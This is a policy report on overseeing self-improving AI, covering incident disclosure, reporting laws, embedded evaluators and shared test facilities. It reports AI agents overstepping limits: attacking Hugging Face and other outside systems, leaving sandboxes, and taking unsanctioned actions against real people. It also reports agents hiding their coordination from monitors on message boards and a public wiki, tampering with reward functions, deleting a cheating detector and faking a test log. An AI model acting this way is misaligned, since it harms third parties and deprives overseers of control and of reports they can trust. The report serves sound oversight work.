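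The sceptics are less convincing than their opponents when they doubt that AI is speeding up research at Anthropic, but more convincing when they doubt that each advance speeds up the next. More data may not bring the two sides to agree soon, because the CSET workshop found that people's forecasts rest on different assumptions about how AI research works, and a year of research at double the usual pace is consistent with either a later plateau or an explosion in progress.

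### What companies could report

IFP wants frontier developers and industry bodies to publish information about trends and risks in automated AI research, because open letters and companies' private studies are not enough to judge claims about it. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes specific measures to track how automation affects both AI progress and oversight. One is the share of research spending that goes to capital, such as computers, instead of people. That share should rise if AI replaces researchers, and companies already have the figures in their accounts. The paper also proposes recording how researchers spend their time and how often AI systems subvert their developers' control.

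The CSET workshop grouped its indicators into tests of broad capability, tests of AI research skills and signs of automation inside companies. The signs of automation are the most useful for setting thresholds and the hardest for outsiders to collect. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives a snapshot of some of them: how much research AI leads, how well people oversee AI agents and how the company divides its compute.

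| Measure | Proposed by | Published now |
|---|---|---|
| Share of research that AI leads | Anthropic | Snapshot from Anthropic |
| Researchers' time; capital's share of spending | Chan and colleagues | Not among Anthropic's three measures |
| Oversight of agents | Anthropic | Snapshot from Anthropic |
| Incidents of AI subversion | Chan and colleagues | Some, through voluntary reports |
| Division of compute | Anthropic | Snapshot from Anthropic, without METR's check |
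| Broad capabilities | Toner and colleagues | Yes for public models; partly for Anthropic's internal ones |

The entry on compute should be read with caution. METR planned to check how Anthropic splits its compute between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped that part of the assessment midway, before METR reached a conclusion.

None of these measures gives *r*. Estimating it requires a company's total research effort, including staff, AI labour and compute for experiments, and the reduction in compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. Suppose cumulative effort doubled while the compute needed fell by a factor of 2.3. Then *r* would be log 2.3 / log 2, or about 1.2. If effort had instead grown by a factor of 2.5, *r* would be about 0.9, and the forecast would change from progress speeding up to progress slowing down. An error of that size is easy to make when nobody agrees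 on how to count an AI agent's work.

Common reporting should therefore begin with definitions. Developers could agree on a fixed starting date, a set of tests held by an outside body, and a rule that internal models count from the day staff begin to use them. They could also publish research effort and software efficiency as index numbers, set to 100 at the starting date, to show growth without revealing absolute amounts. Companies may resist publishing even growth figures. The evidence that Anthropic redacted included METR's estimates of algorithmic progress, which are close to what is needed to calculate *r*.

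## Accidents during testing and how they are reported

Outsiders also depend on developers to tell them about accidents. Between April and July 2026, AI agents being tested at OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) acted on real computer systems they weren't meant to touch, and another group of OpenAI agents took over a public wiki. OpenAI confirmed the wiki case only after journalists reported it.

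### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking ability with ExploitGym, a test that asks agents to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden answer. It ran the test with weaker safeguards than its customers get so that it could see the models' full ability. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the agents, mostly copies of an internal research model, were meant to work alone and offline. They found ways to leave each other messages on a shared internal service and to search the internet for the answers. METR and Redwood Research (2026), which OpenAI brought in to investigate, counted roughly 1,200 agents on this message board. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

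The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained some private data. They also gained full control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters, and OpenAI (2026) found that they had used four accounts on other services. The attack did not improve their scores. Most of the agents already had the right answer but wrongly believed the grader would also check how they had found it.

An OpenAI team noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May. When the shared service crashed on 4 July, the leaders handling the response did not know how significant those signs were. Staff repaired the service and restarted the tests, and by 8 July the agents had a new message board. The agents broke into Hugging Face on 11 July. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI's own alarm went off on 19 July. The company connected the two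 events the next day and disclosed its part on 21 July, about eight weeks after the first warning.

OpenAI then locked away the research model and paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on the models it planned to release. It now monitors the written reasoning of its more capable models whenever they use tools in training or tests. Staff who receive a severe alert should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI already had such monitors but had not run them on these tests. It estimates that its current system would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in.

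### Anthropic's search of its records

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to look for similar cases. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the company's review of 141,006 test runs. The review began on 23 July, and by the next day Anthropic had found three incidents, the earliest from April. All three happened in hacking exercises run with an outside firm, Irregular. The instructions stated that Claude had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

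Claude models broke into the systems of three organisations. In one case they reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In another, Claude published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems downloaded and ran. The first two organisations that Anthropic reached had not noticed anything. Anthropic contacted those affected on 27 July and published its report on 30 July, a week after starting the search and about three months after the first incident.

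Anthropic first judged the incidents to be closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models. A month later, its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also cited the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. By then, Anthropic had installed a classifier that blocks attempts to leave a test environment before they run, and had asked every outside organisation testing unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to follow new rules. The rules call for testers to confirm that each task can be solved, watch runs as they happen, and phrase limits as instructions ("do not access the internet") instead of as claims about the environment.

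### The AI Security Institute's test

AISI, a government body that tests frontier models, describes 122 runs with seven models in its *Incident Report* (2026). It was comparing two simulated networks used to measure hacking skill. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access, so no agent escaped from a sandbox. But in 10 runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the most serious case, an agent submitted malicious code to an open-source project and invented several people to vouch for it. A human maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

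AISI's general security monitoring flagged unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began. Staff ended all the runs within an hour of the alert, and AISI published its account on 4 August. It now requires staff to justify giving any test internet access and is building monitoring that can block actions during a run. It is also adding checks that tasks can be solved as intended, because an error in some prompts had led the agent to believe there was no legitimate solution.

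### The German wiki

OpenAI's agents also used DseWiki, a largely dormant German programming site that anyone could edit, to trade answers and tips during a timed test. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that independent researchers known as the Nightingale collective found more than 15,000 edits by agents. The agents also shared ways to hide from human monitors, and one of them posted a backup page when moderators began deleting material.

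The programmer Willison dates the first posts to 24 May and the end of the main burst to 22 June. Nightingale found that activity stopped abruptly after visitors linked to OpenAI came to the site. If those visitors were OpenAI staff, as the researchers infer, someone at the company knew almost three weeks before the attack on Hugging Face that agents were building message boards.

Reuters broke the story in early September, about ten weeks after the main burst ended. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone and did not say when it had found out. It said it had regarded the episode as a case of misalignment (a model not doing what people intended), for which the industry had no disclosure standard. On 16 September it published its own standard, *Our framework for reporting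 model misalignment*, with six reports of other troubling behaviour from the previous six months. Fried and Sabin (2026) report in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* that the company also introduced a new process for staff to report safety issues internally.

| Case | Activity began | Organisation noticed | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | May, inside OpenAI; July, at Hugging Face | Early signs in late May; alarm on 19 July | 21 July |
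| Anthropic | April | 24 July | 30 July |
| AISI | 25 July | 28 July | 4 August |
| OpenAI and the wiki | 24 May | Not disclosed; probably by 22 June | Early September, by Reuters |

### What the cases mean for self-improvement experiments

None of these agents was trying to improve itself or build a successor. Three of the cases came from hacking tests, which reward persistence and getting around obstacles, and the testers had deliberately removed safeguards. OpenAI later found that its production instructions and software could make a model more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure in ExploitGym. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler warns against treating the OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI cases as one phenomenon, because different controls failed in each.

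The cases also don't give a usable accident rate. Agents misbehaved in 10 of AISI's 122 runs, or 8%, while Anthropic found problems in 6 of 141,006, or about one in 23,500. AISI's figure comes from a single open-ended challenge with internet access turned on, whereas Anthropic's covers every run in which Claude could have got online. Even at the lower rate, an experiment with 10,000 runs would have about a 35% chance of at least one such event if runs were independent.

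The OpenAI case is directly linked to self-improvement because the trouble started in training. Unauthorised communication between agents became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model. So did probing for hidden files and evaluation code, and the training rewarded that probing. A developer that lets a model build its successor would rely on the same kind of process, with less human attention to what it rewards.

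Anthropic tested this directly by training a model on 80 real training environments in which cheating was possible. In simulations, the resulting model broke out of its sandbox, attacked outside systems and tampered with its own reward function. The same model before this training and several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved less. This is better evidence about self-improvement than any of the accidents, though the behaviour was simulated and the training was deliberately bad.

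Flawed environments are also common. During an overhaul in the spring, Anthropic flagged faults, such as broken tasks and opportunities to cheat, in more than 10% of the environments it was using. Its staff had been producing environments faster than its systems could vet them. That gap would probably be wider in experiment B, where a start-up's model writes the training material for its own successor.

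### How incident reporting works

An incident-reporting system has to define what counts as an incident, who must be told and by when, what the public learns, and how the law protects people who speak up. The definition matters most, because a rule that covers only serious harm leaves out near misses, which are events that could have caused harm but did not. The malicious code that a maintainer refused was a near miss, and so were the signs that OpenAI's team saw in May. If a rule had required a report on those signs within 15 days, the report would have been due about a month before the break-in at Hugging Face. It would have helped only if someone had recognised the signs' importance, but having to write a report is one way to make people consider whether such signs matter.

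People whose systems an agent has accessed need to know first, since they may need to change passwords. Regulators need enough detail to spot a pattern, and other developers need to know what to look for. Anthropic had missed the first of its three incidents for months, but found all three within three days of OpenAI's announcement, in a search that no regulator had ordered.

Tim Laseter of the University of Virginia's Darden School of Business therefore wants policy to prioritize rapid disclosure and joint repair. In the school's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance* (2026), he warns that badly designed rules could discourage companies from volunteering information. That is a good reason not to punish a company merely for reporting, but a weaker one for leaving reporting voluntary, because OpenAI was free to disclose the wiki case all summer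 and did not.

Public databases cannot fill the gaps in accident reporting. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs an incident monitor based on news coverage, so it misses accidents that the news does not report. Its entries can also contain errors. An AI-generated summary in the OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Wiki for Covert Coordination* (2026) wrongly dates the episode to 2024.

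### What the law requires

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. It requires a frontier developer to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services and to say whether it involved internal use of a model (Counsel Stack). The public may also file reports. The reports are exempt from public-records requests, but the office must publish anonymised, combined information every year from January 2027. A company that breaks its own published safety framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation (CalMatters, 2025).

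New York's RAISE Act closely follows California's model but shortens the deadline to 72 hours. In Congress, the FRONTIER Act would set the same deadline. The AI Incident Reporting Act would cover models that a company uses only internally. This bill is the closest fit for self-improvement because a clause quoted by IFP includes internal models that can, "when unprompted", materially accelerate or automate AI research.

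| Rule | Status | Deadline | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | In force | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour reports, police or another suitable authority |
| New York, RAISE Act | Takes effect January 2027 | 72 hours | State government |
| US, FRONTIER Act | Bill | 72 hours | Federal government |
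| EU AI Act and code of practice | In force | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity | AI Office and national authorities |

The European rules do not guarantee public disclosure either. The European Commission confirmed that OpenAI had sent it a report on the wiki but would not say when. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that OpenAI had signed the EU code, so its complaint about missing standards was only partly fair. But the code's deadlines are for security breaches and serious harm, and a dormant wiki full of agents' messages fits neither category well. Two members of Congress had asked OpenAI about similar cases after the Hugging Face attack, and one of them said the company refused to answer.

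### Would either state law have covered the OpenAI case?

IFP claims that neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act would have required OpenAI to disclose the attack on Hugging Face. SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

1. Someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
2. A catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm.
3. A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
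4. A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The attack injured no one, and the law's threshold for catastrophe is more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, according to the California Assembly analysis of the bill. Only the fourth category could therefore apply. California could argue that the agents hid their communication and bypassed OpenAI's controls, and that ExploitGym was designed to elicit hacking of a practice target, not of OpenAI's own network. OpenAI could reply that exploiting a software flaw is not the same as deceiving a developer, and that the theft of some test data falls far short of catastrophe. OpenAI's own description of the attack as a "warning shot" about loss of control would weaken the second reply.

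IFP is probably right that SB 53 did not require disclosure, though a confidential report to the state was at least arguably due. If "disclose" means telling the public, IFP is clearly right, because SB 53 would have kept any report confidential. The RAISE Act was not yet in force, and even if it had been, its similar definition would probably have led to the same result.

A duty to report would have added little once OpenAI understood the Hugging Face attack, because the company disclosed it publicly within a day. The duty would have mattered more for the wiki and the warnings in May, which fall even further outside the definition.

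### Protecting the people who report

SB 53 protects employees from retaliation if their work involves assessing the risk of critical safety incidents and they report activities that they reasonably believe create a catastrophic danger or break the law. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* identifies two gaps. The danger must meet the same very high threshold, and outside evaluators get no protection. An OpenAI employee worried about the wiki would have struggled to argue that it threatened 50 lives. Staff at a firm like Irregular, who may be the first to see an accident, could lose a client by reporting it. A federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would extend protection to employees who report AI security vulnerabilities and dangers to public safety.

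Since 1976, pilots, controllers and others in American aviation have sent NASA confidential reports of problems less serious than accidents, such as near misses. NASA removes identifying details and publishes what it learns. It cannot punish anyone, and the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations if the person reported them within ten days. The waiver does not cover accidents or crimes.

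AI developers could copy the neutral recipient and the limited immunity, but anonymity would be much harder to provide. Only a handful of companies run frontier models, while thousands of crews fly similar aircraft, so most people in the field would recognize OpenAI from a description of 1,200 agents on a message board. An AI researcher may also be exposing an employer's mistake, whereas pilots usually report their own. Confidential reporting would therefore suit small, common faults best, such as a broken training environment or a sandbox left open.

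A reporting scheme for self-improvement experiments should cover faults that harm nobody outside the laboratory. The Darwin Gödel Machine agent that deleted its cheating detector would not be reportable under SB 53, and the public knows about it only because the researchers chose to publish. Other groups running similar loops would benefit from hearing about such cases within weeks. Reportable events could include an agent tampering with its tests, unplanned communication between agents, and a fault found in a successor after it passed its acceptance test. The start-up in experiment B could send these reports to its external panel, which could pass on anything useful to others without naming the company.

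## Access for outside evaluators and academics

Outsiders learn from an incident report only what the developer noticed and chose to share. They have to examine the system to find what the developer missed or to check a claim that the system has improved itself. They can examine the most advanced systems only on the developer's terms.

### What a check requires

The Darwin Gödel Machine is among the most open projects in this field, but nobody outside Anthropic can now repeat the original experiment exactly, because Anthropic has retired Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model the agents ran on. Even with the same model, a second run would produce different agents, because the program picks parents partly at random. A rerun could still show whether the method works in general, but outside evaluators need the original logs and the intermediate versions to learn why a particular agent improved or whether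 it cheated.

A frontier developer's research is harder to check. According to The Decoder, METR said after the attack on Hugging Face that independent investigators would need to run every model involved, reproduce the behaviour in similar situations, read complete transcripts and interview staff. They would then try to trace the behaviour to particular training runs and judge whether the developer's fixes dealt with the cause, which could take weeks or months. They would also need computing power for the reruns and the right to publish the results.

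Outside testers often used to get only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research studies whether models secretly work against their developers. Its paper *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests just before release could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, whose causes arose much earlier in development. A model in internal use could poison its successor's training long before outsiders see either model. The danger also depends on the company's monitors and procedures, which a tester cannot judge from the model alone.

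Outside evaluators receive different degrees of access. OpenAI has supported outside tests of early versions of its models since GPT-4. For the pilot described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR use their most capable internal models and read the models' raw reasoning. SecureBio, a biosecurity group, reviewed part of Anthropic's February risk report with access to the unredacted text and 110 pages of extra material. Anthropic answered more than 70 further questions over two months, according to the Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026).

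| Level of access | What outsiders get | What they can check |
|---|---|---|
| Public use | A released model | Scaffold experiments such as A |
| Pre-release testing | An early version, for a limited time | What a successor can do |
| Internal models | Unreleased models and their raw reasoning | Whether models doing the company's research behave safely |
| Confidential documents | Unredacted reports and answers to questions | Whether public claims match private evidence |
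| Limited embedding | Selected training records, saved versions and staff | How training changed a model |
| Employee-like access | Most internal tools, systems and staff | The whole process, including problems nobody thought to ask about |

Outside evaluators can find vulnerabilities even in short visits. METR reports that one of its staff spent three weeks trying to defeat some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities. A METR employee and a Redwood Research employee later spent three weeks on the same exercise at OpenAI and also found new vulnerabilities. Members of the public could not have found these because they have no access to the monitors.

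### Anthropic's arrangement with METR

An embedded assessor is an outside evaluator with standing access to a developer's internal systems and staff. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised in September 2026 to bring in such assessors on an ongoing basis. On 15 October the company announced that it had begun with six people from METR. They have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to tools and systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment team.

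Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. Evaluators see the unpublished material and publish evidence and reasoned conclusions.

The six METR staff on the team cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of Anthropic's models. Anthropic withholds architecture because evaluators also work for other companies, and because it considers these details likely to do damage if they leak and seldom relevant to risk. It may share them when they matter, with explicit internal approval. Other METR staff must stay out of the team's work, even if they work with Anthropic on something else. Within these limits, Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to the team as they would to a colleague working on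 alignment.

METR can publish without Anthropic's approval, but Anthropic can require redactions in categories agreed beforehand. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) notes that the company decides what falls into those categories. METR may say publicly what access it had and whether it thinks a redaction was justified. These terms are much better than those for Anthropic's least trusted evaluators, who see what the company selects and need its approval to publish.

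A METR review from 20 October suggests how much private evidence can add. METR wrote it under older terms that let Anthropic veto the whole document, though Anthropic removed nothing. Private examples of worrying behaviour had persuaded METR that Anthropic's monitors were weaker than the public evidence suggested. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned Anthropic models was low in July, but attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities, not to safeguards or training. It also doubted that Anthropic's methods would have reliably detected a high risk. For self-improving AI, why the risk was low matters more than the conclusion that it was low, because a risk that is low only because models are limited will rise as they improve.

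### OpenAI's four assessors

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged in September to match Anthropic. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, announced narrower arrangements with four organisations. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed.

Apollo Research's pilot bears most directly on self-improvement. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes how six people will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert their own safeguards or those of their successors. They will examine training, tests and internal use, and assess whether monitors would notice the relevant reasoning. Apollo will publish two reports.

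METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, looking for misbehaviour that the company's tests and monitors missed. It can choose its own priorities within that run and sample saved versions of the model. OpenAI and METR have also agreed provisionally on another test of the monitors.

Transluce, a non-profit laboratory, has six weeks from early December to study OpenAI's internal alignment tests. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms in unusual detail. Transluce takes no payment, while OpenAI supplies computing, devices and workspace. Transluce's staff can study at least one internal-only model but cannot publish results about it. They can ask for more access, and will report which requests OpenAI refused. The two organisations intend to carry out a fuller assessment in early 2027.

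Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, will help OpenAI monitor and debug training runs. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some. The work may be useful, but it is not an independent check. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work, and that seems right.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
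|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | Ongoing | Four months | Six weeks |
| Access | Broad, with listed exceptions | Selected models, data, records and staff | A handful of models and selected tests; OpenAI decides on further requests |
| Redaction | Agreed categories, which Anthropic interprets | Confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
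| Other limits | No architecture, customer data or privileged material | Staff statements need OpenAI's formal confirmation or independent proof | No publication about internal-only models |

Apollo's rule on staff statements prevents a careless remark from becoming a published finding, but it also lets OpenAI withhold anything that only its employees know. Apollo can still report that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how that limits Apollo's conclusions.

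Mowshowitz welcomes the pilots but argues that they fall short of Altman's pledge, and Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's. The ban on publishing about internal-only models is the most serious limitation for self-improvement, since those models are the most likely to be building their successors. One advantage of OpenAI's terms is that Transluce's complete findings, including those the public cannot read, will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which sits above the company's management.

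### What readers lost in METR's November report

METR's assessment of how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research is the best test so far of combining deep access with broad redaction rights. Bot Mutiny reports that METR took no payment for the assessment but used free tokens (prepaid use of Claude), mostly to analyse data. METR's access included forecasts for a future model and internal analyses of the speed-up. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and described its heavy redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

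Readers got the conclusion that no obvious bottleneck would stop further acceleration, but not the analysis behind it. Mowshowitz thinks the published benchmark figures are only the part of the argument that METR was allowed to make. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to put it together, so other experts might have read it differently. Evidence of this kind could help settle disputes such as the one between Tadepalli and Davidson over research compute.

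METR had the right to say that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on that material. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. These disclosures keep readers from mistaking the public evidence for all the evidence behind the findings.

The October terms would limit Anthropic's redactions to the agreed categories, which might have kept some of this evidence in, but Anthropic would still have decided what fitted those categories. Anthropic removed nothing from METR's review of misalignment and a great deal from METR's assessment of acceleration, probably because evidence of what makes AI research faster can also be used to make it faster. Redactions will therefore tend to fall most heavily on evidence about self-improvement.

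### How restrictions keep academics out

None of the evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have announced is a university. Academics mostly have the access listed at the bottom of the table, to models that anyone can rent, and providers restrict even that. Both companies' terms of service forbid customers to use their models to develop competing ones. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, points out that reproducing a test may require a model's weights, which neither company provides for its flagship models.

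In June 2026 Anthropic limited the help that Claude gives with frontier model development. There is a reasonable safety case for such limits. A developer that worries about self-improvement should not sell the means for it to every paying customer, and a provider can monitor a hosted model far more easily than a downloaded one. But the work needed to train a dangerous successor looks much like the work needed to study how successors become dangerous, so a broad limit would restrict both.

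The effect on research depends heavily on whether users can tell when a limit applies. Suppose a model's suggestions for changing a training recipe are useful 20% of the time, and a provider quietly makes half of its answers useless. Researchers would measure 10% and conclude that the model was half as good at improving AI as it really is. A regulator relying on them would think the model was further from a threshold than it is. If the provider refused those requests openly, the researchers could count the refusals separately and would still measure 20% on the rest.

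Limits on hosted models may also push researchers towards experiment B's arrangement, in which a start-up trains successors to an open-weight model. Such a model is better for repeatable science because nobody can retire it or quietly change it, but nobody can supervise its use either. A better rule would let an identified research group use the restricted functions for a described experiment, with safeguards suited to the experiment's risk.

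### Who can do the work

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is not a meaningful check. METR has about 35 employees, only some of whom evaluate models, while Anthropic has thousands of staff. METR has acknowledged strong social ties between some of its staff and employees of AI companies, and it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. It refuses cash from developers but accepts tokens, which Gyges values in the millions of dollars. Gyges also traces a $10 million grant back to a funder whose main donors are investors in Anthropic. Anthropic can also end the arrangement at any time.

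The last objection is the strongest. METR has published disagreements with Anthropic, which is decent evidence that its ties have not silenced it, but it cannot make Anthropic keep giving it access. Anthropic compares outside evaluators to bank examiners, whose access is backed by law.

How severe the staff shortage is depends on the task. METR's November assessment took about 27 person-weeks (2.5 people for 11 weeks). Repeating it twice a year at ten companies would take about 550 person-weeks, or roughly 12 full-time people. That is a lot for METR but not for an industry of this size. It would take far more people to monitor everything that thousands of employees and their AI agents do, or to check the universities and start-ups that run smaller self-improvement loops.

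Non-profit evaluators seem to have enough money. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. Businesses may provide much more, since Anthropic and the consultancy Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation and related work over five years. Anthropic pays for Accenture's evaluations directly, although it says evaluators should not depend financially on the company they assess. In the long run it would prefer a pooled fund or government money, but neither exists yet. It aims to have a proposal by 15 December on how governments could support embedded evaluators.

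Hiring evaluators is easier than ensuring their independence, because people who understand frontier training well enough to assess it have often worked at a frontier developer or may want to later. OpenAI's protocols include conflict-of-interest disclosures and cooling-off periods, which help if they are long enough. A rule that excluded everyone with friends at a developer would probably leave too few competent people currently, so evaluators should at least publish their ties and keep conflicted staff away from the relevant work.

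### Fairer access and developers' objections

Each company now chooses its own evaluators and negotiates terms with them separately. Solaiman warns that inconsistent methods make results hard to compare. Transluce plans to document its working conditions using AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to confirm or refute specific safety claims and report publicly on each. For self-improving AI, one such claim might be that no successor has altered its own acceptance test.

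A neutral body could go further and decide who gets access. Developers would set aside visitor places, computing credits and older model versions, and a panel of scientists would rank the applications, much as observatories allocate telescope time. A developer could object to an applicant on security grounds but not because it disliked the research question. The body would also have to pay for travel and salaries, or the places would go to groups that already have money.

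Academics who use public models need legal protection more than they need on-site access. A researcher testing whether an agent will tamper with its benchmark may look to the provider like someone attempting misuse. Since 2022 the US Justice Department has told prosecutors not to charge good-faith security researchers under the main computer-crime law, but a provider can still close their accounts or sue them for breach of contract. Developers could promise not to ban or sue researchers who test only systems they have permission to use, report dangerous flaws privately first and wait an agreed time before publishing. The time limit is essential, because without it a developer could postpone publication indefinitely.

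Some material is too sensitive to send to outside researchers. The US Census Bureau lets approved academics analyse confidential records in secure research centres, where staff check results before releasing them. Outside evaluators and academics could study a developer's training logs and intermediate models in a similar centre. Ideally, someone other than the developer would check the results before release.

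Developers have good reason to worry about security. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in March and tried to reach internal data in May through a connection it had exposed by mistake. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near misses. Having evaluators work on the developer's own machines, as METR does at Anthropic, removes much of this risk. Evaluators can still remember what they saw, though, which matters because METR works at both Anthropic and OpenAI.

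Trade secrets are a harder problem because redacting them protects the company's lead as well as protecting the public from a faster race. Outsiders cannot tell which purpose a given redaction serves, and the company has little reason to distinguish them. A neutral reader could see the full text and rule on each disputed redaction. OpenAI's board committee will see Transluce's full findings, but it belongs to OpenAI's own foundation. Mowshowitz wants Congress to subpoena Anthropic for METR's complete report, which would let people the company did not choose see the evidence.

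## Shared computing, test facilities and verification technology

Academics could do much of their research on self-improvement without a frontier model if they had a safe place to run experiments. Currently, each group builds its own sandbox, writes its own tests and risks having the company that rents out the model retire it mid-study. A shared facility could provide sandboxes, tests and lasting access to models for many groups at once.

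### What a shared facility would contain

The core of the shared infrastructure would be a computing cluster cut off from the internet, with standard sandboxes on it. *Infinity Machine* (2026), which describes a self-improving research agent, shows a good way to divide up the work, with each phase running in a fresh sandbox. The agent that searches the literature for an open problem has network access, but the program that checks solutions runs without it. That program must first give the right results on at least four cases with known outcomes, including invalid solutions it must reject. Another agent then tries to get invalid solutions past it.

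Specialists could test the isolation of a standard sandbox once for everyone, which might have caught the open connection in Anthropic's hacking exercises. But one undetected flaw would affect every group, so staff should also test the isolation before each run. The model in Experiment A, the university group's self-editing agent, runs on a company's servers, so the experiment's sandbox needs one permitted connection to them, unless the facility hosts an open-weight model instead.

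The facility would also need common tests. *RSI-Atlas* (2026) counts an improvement only if it beats a specific earlier method under a frozen protocol and an evaluator confirms it by running the code instead of trusting the agent's report. The agent receives a public package, while only the evaluator receives the private package containing the reference results, held-out labels and scoring program. These safeguards would have defeated the Darwin Gödel Machine agent that faked a test log. However, the tasks come from 4,959 published papers, so a model may already have read about the improvement it is supposed to find.

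Logs can be made tamper-evident with a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the data behind it. Each log entry *e*ₖ gets a hash that also covers the previous one:

*h*ₖ = *H*(*h*ₖ₋₁, *e*ₖ)

Rewriting an old entry changes every later hash. If the facility sends its newest hash to an outside body every hour, that body can detect any later rewriting without learning anything about the experiment. Hashes cannot show that an entry was true when it was written, so the agent still must not write its own log.

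Storing every version is cheap for smaller models. A model with 30 billion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up 60 gigabytes, so a chain of 50 successors would fit in 3 terabytes. Trained staff would cost more than storage, and they would review plans, watch runs, stop them when necessary and check whatever leaves the facility.

### Which experiments would fit

Many experiments need little computing power. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a study of the algorithmic innovations behind two large language models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Around half of these innovations took less computing power to develop than eight H100s, a type of Nvidia AI chip, provide. A shared facility could easily host experiment A, and also experiment B if the start-up's open-weight model were moderately sized.

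Results from small experiments do not always hold at scale. Scher notes that several of the most important innovations bring different benefits in small and large training runs. A shared facility could therefore show that an acceptance test catches a planted fault in a small model, but not that it would catch the same fault in a frontier model.

Experiment C, in which agents do most of a frontier developer's research, has to stay on the developer's own cluster. It needs the developer's hardware and its unreleased weights, code and data, and storing copies of those files elsewhere would give thieves a second target. The shared facility could still develop tests for embedded assessors to run inside the developer.

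### What exists now

The US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) connects researchers with computers, data and models that agencies and companies provide. The National Science Foundation (NSF) launched it as a pilot in 2024. By October 2025, it had served more than 400 research teams and had 14 federal agencies and 28 private partners, according to CPS-VO's *NSF Announces Funding to Establish the National AI Research Resource Operations Center*. The pilot was due to expire in January 2026, but GovExec (2026) reports that NSF is making it permanent.

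NSF has awarded the San Diego Supercomputer Center $35 million over five years to run NAIRR, as Bruch (2026) announced in September. The money covers coordination and support, not new machines, according to Grantexec's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*. In August, NSF announced a $100 million programme of regional computing hubs. Together, the two sums are about a third of what Recursive alone committed to spend on Amazon's computers.

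Britain's AI Research Resource includes Isambard-AI in Bristol, which opened in 2025 with 5,448 Nvidia chips, and a smaller machine in Cambridge called Dawn. Isambard-AI could run about 680 eight-chip experiments at once if each of its chips roughly equals an H100. The European Union's EuroHPC programme has a larger machine, JUPITER in Germany, with about 24,000 similar chips. EuroHPC's "AI Factories" offer computing time and technical help to researchers, start-ups and small firms.

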